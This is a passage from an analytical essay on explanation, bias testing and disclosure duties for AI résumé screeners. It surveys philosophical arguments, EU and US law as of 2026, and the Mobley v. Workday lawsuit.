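The argument fits a moderation filter on a large platform better than a résumé screener at a small firm. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions, and a firm hiring one accountant hardly governs the applicants. The screener's vendor may come closer to governing them. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. A vendor that screened applicants for thousands of employers would have similar influence over a labour market.

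### Contesting a decision

A job applicant who knows what data an employer used can correct a wrong date. But she may accept the data and object to an inference drawn from it, for example that a two-year career break shows a lack of commitment. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that she needs an explanation to make this kind of objection, because she can't respond to reasoning she hasn't seen.

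A rejected applicant therefore needs more from an explanation to contest a decision than to plan. The explanation has to address her own case and be faithful to how the software reached its decision. If the software penalised her career break but the rejection letter cites a lack of management experience, she will spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing. Most of the methods examined so far can't guarantee a faithful explanation.

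Buijsman accepts that explanations of current systems are usually inadequate, and proposes giving the software a different role. At one health insurance company, a system automatically paid any claim that scored high enough. Employees assessed the rest without its help, so a person could explain every refusal.

An employer could similarly let software advance the strongest applicants and have a person read all the other applications. But interviews are limited, whereas paying one insurance claim doesn't stop the insurer from paying another. Suppose there are 200 applicants and 20 interviews. If the software fills 15 of the interviews, the other 185 applicants compete for five. A recruiter can give each rejected applicant a reason, but for many the real reason will be that the software had already given those 15 interviews to other people. The employer would still need to test the software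 for bias in whom it advances.

### Are people any easier to understand?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object that critics hold software to a standard that people can't meet. Human decision-makers rely on intuitions and first impressions, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Even after months of thought, they usually name one decisive factor and defend it in a few sentences. Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation, but think that explanations of software's decisions should be at this practical level. They worry that demanding access to the software's inner workings would keep better systems out of the areas that need them most.

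Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if this is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. But the worry could be justified even if the first premise is true, since both people and software may need to be more transparent. If a recruiter can't say why she rejected someone, that is a reason to improve the hiring process, not to accept another process with the same fault.

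Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. A hiring panel can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it considered and who had the authority to decide. An employer that uses software could do the same.

There are also good reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people in some respects. A popular model's bias can affect applicants to many employers at once, whereas a recruiter's prejudice affects the applicants that recruiter sees. Software is also easier to test for bias. Zerilli and colleagues' practical standard suits applicants better than developers, because a developer repairing a model may need technical details that would be useless to an applicant.

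### Accuracy and simpler models

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Most patients will take a treatment that works whether or not anyone knows why. Rejecting an accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it might leave diseases undetected.

Lazar answers that medicine has three features that many other uses of AI lack. Researchers can verify a treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Hiring largely lacks all three. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have performed, so it can measure accuracy only for those it hired. Applicants often know little about the employer, and the employer may prefer a quick and cheap process to one that considers every applicant carefully.

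An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions either. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. Relying too much on a system can also cause problems. In the Dell'Acqua study mentioned earlier, 181 recruiters evaluated 44 candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one.

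These results undermine the idea that accuracy is all that matters, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have improved people's decisions little or not at all, and suggests this is because the methods didn't make the systems understandable. In a few studies, explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from results no longer counts against it.

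The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stricter position in 2019, arguing that organisations should use models people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, rather than trying to explain opaque ones. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument about the right to contest automated decisions: an explanation produced after the fact only approximates the model's reasoning, so it is unreliable for overturning an unfair decision. The usual reply is that simpler models are less accurate, though Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.

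This proposal is harder to apply to text than to tables of data, since a model simple enough to inspect is unlikely to process a cover letter well. The admissions rubric described earlier only partly solves this problem, because an opaque language model still scored the applications.

Vredenburgh takes a position between London's and Rudin's. When a high-stakes decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, an opaque process is unacceptable if it keeps them from learning how to comply with the rules. When the decision distributes a benefit people compete for, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it leaves them equally well placed to compete. A job interview probably belongs in the second category, but the employer would still have to tell all applicants the criteria, because otherwise those with friends in the company would have an advantage.

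### Gaming, trade secrets and private data

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several other objections to full transparency. People who know how a system works may game it, competitors may copy it, and publishing the data may violate the privacy of the people it describes.

The harm from gaming depends on what the employer reveals. Applicants who are told that the word "Python" raises their score will add it to their résumés whether or not they can program, but if they are told that the job involves writing Python, some will learn it, which also helps the employer. Vredenburgh argues more generally that causal explanations encourage people to acquire qualities that matter instead of imitating the signs of them. Lazar adds that an organisation can explain a sensitive system to the public's representatives in a secure setting, much as an army might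 explain a secret operation to elected officials but not to its enemies.

Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold a model's code or weights, but a poor reason to withhold the criteria for a job. An employer can say that it values experience with payroll software without revealing how the vendor built the screener. Privacy is a strong reason not to publish the résumés used to train a model, but the developer can still describe the people in them, for example by country, occupation and language, without identifying anyone.

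### Duties that don't depend on explanation

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe proper consideration to the people they make decisions about. This involves duties about what decision-makers believe as well as what they do, and automated systems can lead them to violate these duties. If this is right, an employer who relies on a score it has no good reason to believe may wrong an applicant even if she never asks for an explanation.

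In 2016, Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit made an influential case for wider duties in language technology. Texts carry information about their authors, and systems trained on one group's language may work badly for others, but researchers had tended to think of their material as text rather than as people. Hovy and Spruit suggested asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. This question is useful for a résumé screener because the system could pass uncertain cases to a person.

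The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics requires members to avoid discrimination, evaluate systems thoroughly for risks, and undo or mitigate unintended harm as far as possible. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language researchers, has adopted the same code. The code applies to members as professionals, so an employer who buys a screening product may never have heard of it.

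Two recent guides turn such principles into practical advice. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis et al., 2024) draws its recommendations from hundreds of papers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng et al., 2025) took 16 months to develop and draws on consultations with experts from universities and industry.

Both guides start with the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. Smith and colleagues also ask whether a model could cause harm even when it succeeds. They criticise a Stanford model that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A wrong label could harm someone, but so could a correct one, since some countries punish homosexuality and some families reject gay children. Better accuracy wouldn't solve this problem. The same would be true of a hiring tool that inferred applicants' religion from their writing, and the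 right decision would be not to build or use it.

If a project goes ahead, Ungless and colleagues advise developers to involve affected communities before development begins, when people can still object to the idea or change it. They also recommend an ethics review board and an internal audit procedure that runs throughout the project. Consultation can reveal problems the developer wouldn't think to test for. If a developer tests only how a screener treats names, for example, speakers of African American English might ask how it treats their dialect.

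Changing the prompt or model can change the bias, so deployers need to keep testing and tracking real outcomes after release. If they find a bias, they should also reconsider the cases of people it has already affected, since correcting the system helps only future applicants.

A completed checklist is weak evidence that anyone has met these duties. Smith and colleagues deliberately let practitioners decide what is right or wrong in a given case. A vendor could answer every question on the checklist, record a serious risk and release the product anyway.

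### What developers write down

Deployers depend on developers' documentation because they rarely see how a model was made. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the dialects in a dataset and the backgrounds of the speakers and the people who labelled the data. Soon afterwards, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which state what a model is for and report its performance separately for different groups.

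Data statements and model cards could prevent some bad deployments. A data statement might show that a toxicity filter's training data contained very little African American English, so a platform would know to test the filter on that dialect before deploying it. A model card might show that the developer never evaluated the model for hiring. Neither document can establish that a particular employer's system is fair, because the developer doesn't know the employer's prompt or applicants.

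Developers' documentation often leaves out the information deployers most need. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks, but Lazar notes that the company disclosed neither the training data nor the number of parameters. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the sections on training most consistently, but the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the most neglected.

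The largest developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them from 14 to 95 out of 100, so the criteria alone can't explain the low scores. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition used some different criteria and included new companies. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and the effects of their models after release, both of which matter a great deal for bias.

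### One rejected applicant

Suppose a vendor builds a résumé screener on another company's language model. The vendor tests it on 1,000 résumés, each in a male and a female version, and the screener advances 40% of both. An employer then adds a description of its culture to the prompt. The screener would now advance 42% of the female versions and 36% of the male ones. These numbers are invented, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps at least this large after similar changes. The screener rejects a man, who asks the employer why.

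A rejected job applicant can't discover bias himself because he has only one résumé and one rejection. The organisations involved can each find out and change different things.

| Organisation | What it can find out | What it can change | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | How the model behaves in general tests and what it represents internally | The model itself | Test results by group, known limitations, and warnings about unsuitable uses |
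| Vendor, which developed the screener | How the product behaves with different prompts and employers | The choice of model, the standard instructions and the controls available to employers | A way for employers to run tests, notice of updates, and repairs |
| Employer, the deployer | How its own prompt affects decisions, and whom it selected | The prompt, the cut-off, and whether to use the product | An answer to the applicant, a review, and a remedy |

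The vendor's test was sound, but its results were no longer reliable once the employer changed the prompt. The employer could have found the gap by repeating the test with its own prompt. The employer can probably also remove the gap fastest, by deleting the description or no longer using the screener. Editing the model's internals might last longer, but only an organisation with access to them can do that.

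The employer owes the applicant an answer because it chose the software, wrote the final prompt, holds the records and made the decision. "The software rejected you" wouldn't be adequate under Lazar's standard of accountability, which requires an account of what the people involved did. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, includes this among six types of explanation. A "responsibility explanation" covers who developed and managed a system and whom to contact for a human review.

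The applicant should therefore learn the criteria for the job, the main reason for his rejection, as far as the employer can establish it, and how to have a person reconsider it. The employer should also run the male and female versions of his résumé through the screener, several times if its answers vary. With the employer's prompt, the screener would reject 640 male versions and 580 female versions of the résumés in the vendor's set. If every difference between paired versions went against the man, 60 of the 640 rejected male versions, about 9%, would have advanced as women. So the gap alone doesn't show that sex changed the result for this applicant, but the test of his own résumé might.

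If it did change the result, the employer should not only tell him so but also assess him again without the faulty prompt. It owes the same reassessment to other men in his position, whether or not they complained. If it has already filled the job, it could offer them interviews for the next suitable vacancy.

The vendor and the model's developer usually can't give the applicant an individual answer, because they may not know his application or the employer's criteria. But they share the blame if they knew that company descriptions could bring back a bias and didn't warn employers. Employers should not use a product for hiring if the vendor won't let them test it or changes the model without telling them, because this prevents them from meeting their duties to applicants.

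Once one employer reports the gap, the vendor should also test the prompts that other employers use and tell them what it finds, because only the vendor can compare results across its customers.

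## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

As of December 2026, a rejected job applicant has a stronger legal claim to know that software assessed her than to know why it gave her a low score, and almost no claim to know how it treats people like her. Of the main regimes in Europe and the United States, only New York City's requires employers to publish how selection rates compare between groups, and few employers have done so. Lawmakers in Brussels and Colorado had planned broader duties but postponed or repealed many of them in 2026.

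### Notice that a system is used

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool on them, and must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion the employer reached in another way. An employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight can treat the tool as outside the law.

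From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give people similar notice before using automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring. The notice must explain how the technology works and how to opt out. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations apply only when the technology replaces human judgement, so they don't apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

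The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers far more. From 1 January 2027, employers must give notice whenever a tool's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the result, even if a person makes the decision. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. The law exempts content moderation and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used AI to summarise what candidates said. Such summaries could affect who gets the job without anyone having to tell the candidates.

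In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will extend this to decisions that software only helps to make. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

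Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone everything, as the table shows for the four articles that matter most here.

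| Article of the AI Act | Main duty | Who receives the information | Start date for hiring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that describe a system's abilities and limits | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Notice that a high-risk system contributes to a decision | Applicants and workers | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with AI, and labels on synthetic content | Users and the public | 2 August 2026 |
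| 86 | An explanation of an individual decision | Affected people who ask | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. A chatbot that interviews candidates must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. A system that only screens résumés never interacts with the applicants, so Article 50 does not require anyone to tell them about it.

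### Reasons for a decision

Among American organisations, lenders must give the most specific reasons for their decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or say that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official interpretation in effect requires the reasons to be faithful, because they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

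The interpretation also suggests how a lender using a scorecard can pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose she gets 10 points for time in her job and 25 for payment history, while that group averaged 30 and 28. She is 20 points short on the first factor and 3 on the second, so the lender should tell her that she has not been in her job long enough.

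A language model that reads a loan application has no such list of points. To explain a decision, the lender would have to rely on an attribution method or the model's own explanation, and neither reliably reflects how the model reached it. No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons like the one borrowers have.

European rights depend less on the type of decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

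Article 22 can apply to an organisation that produces a score even if another organisation uses it to make the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency had scored her. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under the agency's interpretation, the agency could have refused to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

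The reasoning probably extends to hiring. If an employer almost always rejects applicants who score below 70, calling the score a recommendation should not keep it outside Article 22. Whether the employer or the vendor owes the explanation would depend on the vendor's role. The employer would normally owe it if the vendor scores people only on the employer's instructions. A vendor that builds and sells its own profiles would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

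In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm resisted. The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data.

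An explanation of an automated credit decision must allow the person to understand and challenge it, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. Handing over a formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that the firm could instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

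An employer might comply by telling a rejected applicant that two more years of payroll experience would have taken her above the cut-off. This could be true and useful to her without revealing that a man with the same résumé would have passed. The ruling entitles her to an account of how the employer used her data, but not to other people's results. She could ask whether a different name or college would have changed her score, but the ruling doesn't clearly require the employer to test this if it did not knowingly use name or college as a criterion.

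Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human helps to make. People who believe such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The recital, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a minor role may not be enough. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

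It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text of the provision, places it in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

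The European Union also amended Article 111, under which the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Every screener employers use today is already on the market, so an applicant who invoked Article 86 now would probably fail, and an employer who keeps an unchanged screener might avoid the duty even after December 2027. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, though the regulation doesn't mention that case. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

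People who do obtain an explanation may find it vague, since "main elements" could mean a list of criteria or an analysis of one résumé. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and link them to enforcement and redress.

California's regulations will let applicants ask for the logic behind an automated output and how the business used that output, though the business can withhold trade secrets. Under Colorado's law, which offers less, an employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, but does not have to give reasons. On request, the applicant can also learn the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

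The applicant can also correct factual errors, but not predictions or scores. She can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the employer must arrange this only where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law does not entitle the applicant to see them. The state attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and these could make the disclosures more specific.

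### Published test results

Local Law 144 bars an employer from using a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median and divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group.

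An impact ratio based on the median score may not show the disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 58 from group A and 42 from group B score above the median. The published impact ratio is 42/58, or 0.72. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them come from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25.

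The rules also allow an employer to rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, if that employer contributed data or has never used the tool before. A pooled audit may be weak evidence of how the tool behaves with one employer's prompt and applicants. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and nobody has to test for age or disability bias. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.25 and continue to use the tool.

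Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the narrow definition. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Employers have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because a poor published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case.

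The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because candidates who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

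Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required more of companies, but it never took effect. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to assess the impact of their systems every year. Legislators had already postponed the Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 when xAI, an AI company, sued to block it. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

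The replacement drops the annual assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, the duty to prevent discrimination. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. A presidential order of December 2025 had singled out the 2024 act on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's pending challenge could postpone the new law.

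Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado, and the new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for it. But a rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice or disclosure. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can take action. For the first year, legislators budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position to implement the law.

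California encourages employers to test their systems for bias but doesn't require it. Under employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results, so an employer that never tested has less evidence to offer in its defence.

Federal law used to provide a similar incentive. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even unintentionally, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. Congress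 has not changed the statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are doing. But they need figures on group outcomes, which employers outside New York City rarely have to publish.

### Sensitive data and bias tests in Europe

To calculate impact ratios by ethnicity, European employers need to know their applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing such data. The prohibition also covers data on religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. Article 4a has applied since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

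An organisation may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must also be inadequate for this. The organisation has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

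These conditions affect which kind of audit an employer can run. A paired-input audit can use invented résumés, so an employer who only wants to know whether a name changes the score probably can't justify collecting applicants' ethnicity. An employer who wants to compare real applicants' results by ethnicity has a much stronger case for collecting it, because invented résumés can't show how real applicants fared. The ban on sharing the data with other parties may make it harder to hire an outside auditor.

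Article 4a only gives deployers a permission, and it expressly creates no duty to look for bias. From December 2027, Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases and take steps against them. This duty concerns data management and does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for a particular employer.

### Documentation for deployers and regulators

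Much of the information that must be disclosed under the AI Act will never reach job applicants. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups and any features that help to explain its output. An employer's answer under Article 86 will depend heavily on these instructions, because few employers could work out for themselves why a vendor's screener gave a certain score.

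An employer may also skip the vendor and ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the developer's legal duties. The original developer must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the amended article releases the original developer from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all of the developer's duties and little of the information needed to meet them. Article 25 is also among the provisions postponed to December 2027.

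Regulators will be able to see more, because developers must prepare technical documentation that shows how a high-risk system complies with the Act. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the AI supervisory authority, which must request it from the developer or deployer if necessary. A complaint to an equality body may therefore help a rejected applicant more than her own request for an explanation, since that body could investigate how the system treats whole groups.

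Colorado's law requires developers to tell deployers about harmful uses, training data and limitations they know of, and to notify them of important updates. An employer that hears of an update can repeat its bias tests. But developers have to disclose only what they know, and the law does not require them to test for differences between groups. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years, which could help an applicant who later sues.

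### What one applicant could find out

The table compares the position of a rejected applicant under each regime. Credit law covers only people who apply for loans.

| Regime | When it applies | What she could learn | Does it require a test of unequal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software decides alone, or its score largely settles the matter | How the software used her data, and perhaps what would have changed the result | No |
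| AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | A high-risk system contributes to the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, but developers must examine their data for bias |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | The principal reasons | No |
| US employment law | An employer makes any hiring decision | Usually nothing unless she sues | No |
| New York City | The output is the only or weightiest factor, or overrules others | Which qualifications the tool assesses, and its impact ratios | Yes, every year |
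| California, privacy rules from January 2027 | Software replaces human judgement | The logic of the output and how the employer used it | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The output materially influences the decision | The software's role, name and developer, and the sources of her data | No |

Several of these rights depend on how much a person contributed to the decision. An employer could avoid the Californian privacy rules, and perhaps Article 22 of the GDPR, by having a recruiter review each recommendation. Yet Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that people who make the final choice may still follow biased recommendations. Colorado's definition of human review addresses this by requiring the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. To check whether reviewers do so, the attorney general would need to know how often they override the software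 and for whom, but the law does not specifically require employers to record this.

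## When does an explanation fail as a remedy?

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the employer's software selects 200 from group A and 120 from group B for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, an impact ratio of 0.60. The employer then sends each of the 680 rejected applicants a letter giving a true reason, such as too little experience with payroll software, but none of the letters reveals the difference in selection rates.

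Even if the rejected applicants compared all 680 letters, they could not tell whether the software rejected group B at a higher rate than group A, because the letters leave out everyone who succeeded. Group A received 300 of the letters and group B received 380. If 500 people from each group applied, the software rejected 60% of group A and 76% of group B. But if 500 people from group A and 633 from group B applied, it rejected 60% of both groups.

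An explanation can help correct a mistake about one applicant. It helps much less with a pattern across many applicants, because people need to see others' results to find the pattern, and only someone who can change the system can end it.

### What a reason leaves undone

Some true reasons are useless to the person who receives them. An applicant who lacks experience with payroll software can gain it, but one whose score fell because of a two-year career break can't undo the break. If the screening software penalises an applicant's college, she could leave it off her résumé, but then she has to hide a degree to get fair treatment.

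Explaining a decision also doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider it. She might reply that she took the break for cancer treatment, and the employer could still do nothing. Even where the law gives her a human review, the reviewer may just follow the software's advice.

Applicants have to find the bias, even though they have the least information. The employer could calculate the ratio of 0.60 from its own records in a few minutes, but an applicant would have to trace hundreds of other applicants, including the successful ones, and ask about their race or sex. This may be one reason so few people sue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that, according to experts, many applicants don't know when employers use AI, and suing over new technology is complicated.

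Finally, an employer may treat disclosure as a substitute for fixing the software. After sending 680 honest letters, it can call itself transparent and leave the software as it is. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) calls this kind of mistake a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy.

The legal scholars Edwards and Veale made the argument more fully in an earlier article on European data protection law, *Slave to the Algorithm*. Data protection gives rights to individuals, but the harm from algorithms typically comes from how they classify groups. Edwards and Veale reviewed well-known cases of harm and concluded that the GDPR's rights would often have done little to help the victims. They feared that people, who already give meaningless consent online, would get "meaningless transparency" as well.

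They wrote before the GDPR took effect, and some of their doubts look too strong after the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings. But those rulings concern a person's own data, so the objection about groups still holds.

Ananny and Crawford argue more broadly in *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limits of transparency, that being able to see a system does not guarantee that anyone can understand or govern it, or that anyone will have to deal with the problems they see. This criticism applies to group statistics as well as to reasons given to individuals, since New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer publish a poor ratio and keep using the software. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A published ratio is more likely to matter if a union, a regulator or a journalist reads it and can ask what the employer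 did next.

### What explanations can still do

Defenders of explanations can reply that many applicants are rejected because of plain errors. If the rejection letter says that an applicant lacks a licence she actually holds, she can send a copy. Without the letter she would not have known about the mistake, and comparing groups would not have revealed it either.

A true reason can also give someone grounds for an appeal, as Buijsman argues, and perhaps for a legal claim. Someone rejected because of a career break she took for medical treatment may not need anyone else's results to challenge the decision. Edwards and Veale accept that explanations focused on a person's own case are promising, but they object to relying on individual rights as the main remedy.

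Reasons can also help an auditor, if the employer keeps them. Suppose career breaks are the reason given in 30 of the 300 letters to group A (10%) and 110 of the 380 to group B (29%). The difference suggests that the auditor should examine how career breaks affect decisions. But all these benefits depend on the reasons being faithful, and a company can choose or manipulate explanations so that they look harmless.

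### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software shows how far an applicant can get without reasons for a rejection or figures comparing groups. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. In February 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. According to TechTarget's *Lawsuit alleges Workday's AI enables hiring bias*, he said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers he believed used the software and been rejected every time.

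The court dismissed Mobley's complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the tools was allegedly discriminatory. Like the applicants with the 680 letters, he knew only his own results.

Mobley (2024), in *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, wrote that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017. One night in 2022 he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned him down for a job whose requirements, he said, matched the contract work he was already doing there. For a job at Duke Energy, he completed a Workday-branded assessment, got no feedback and never learned why the company rejected him. He argued that his college and long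 work history could act as proxies for race and age.

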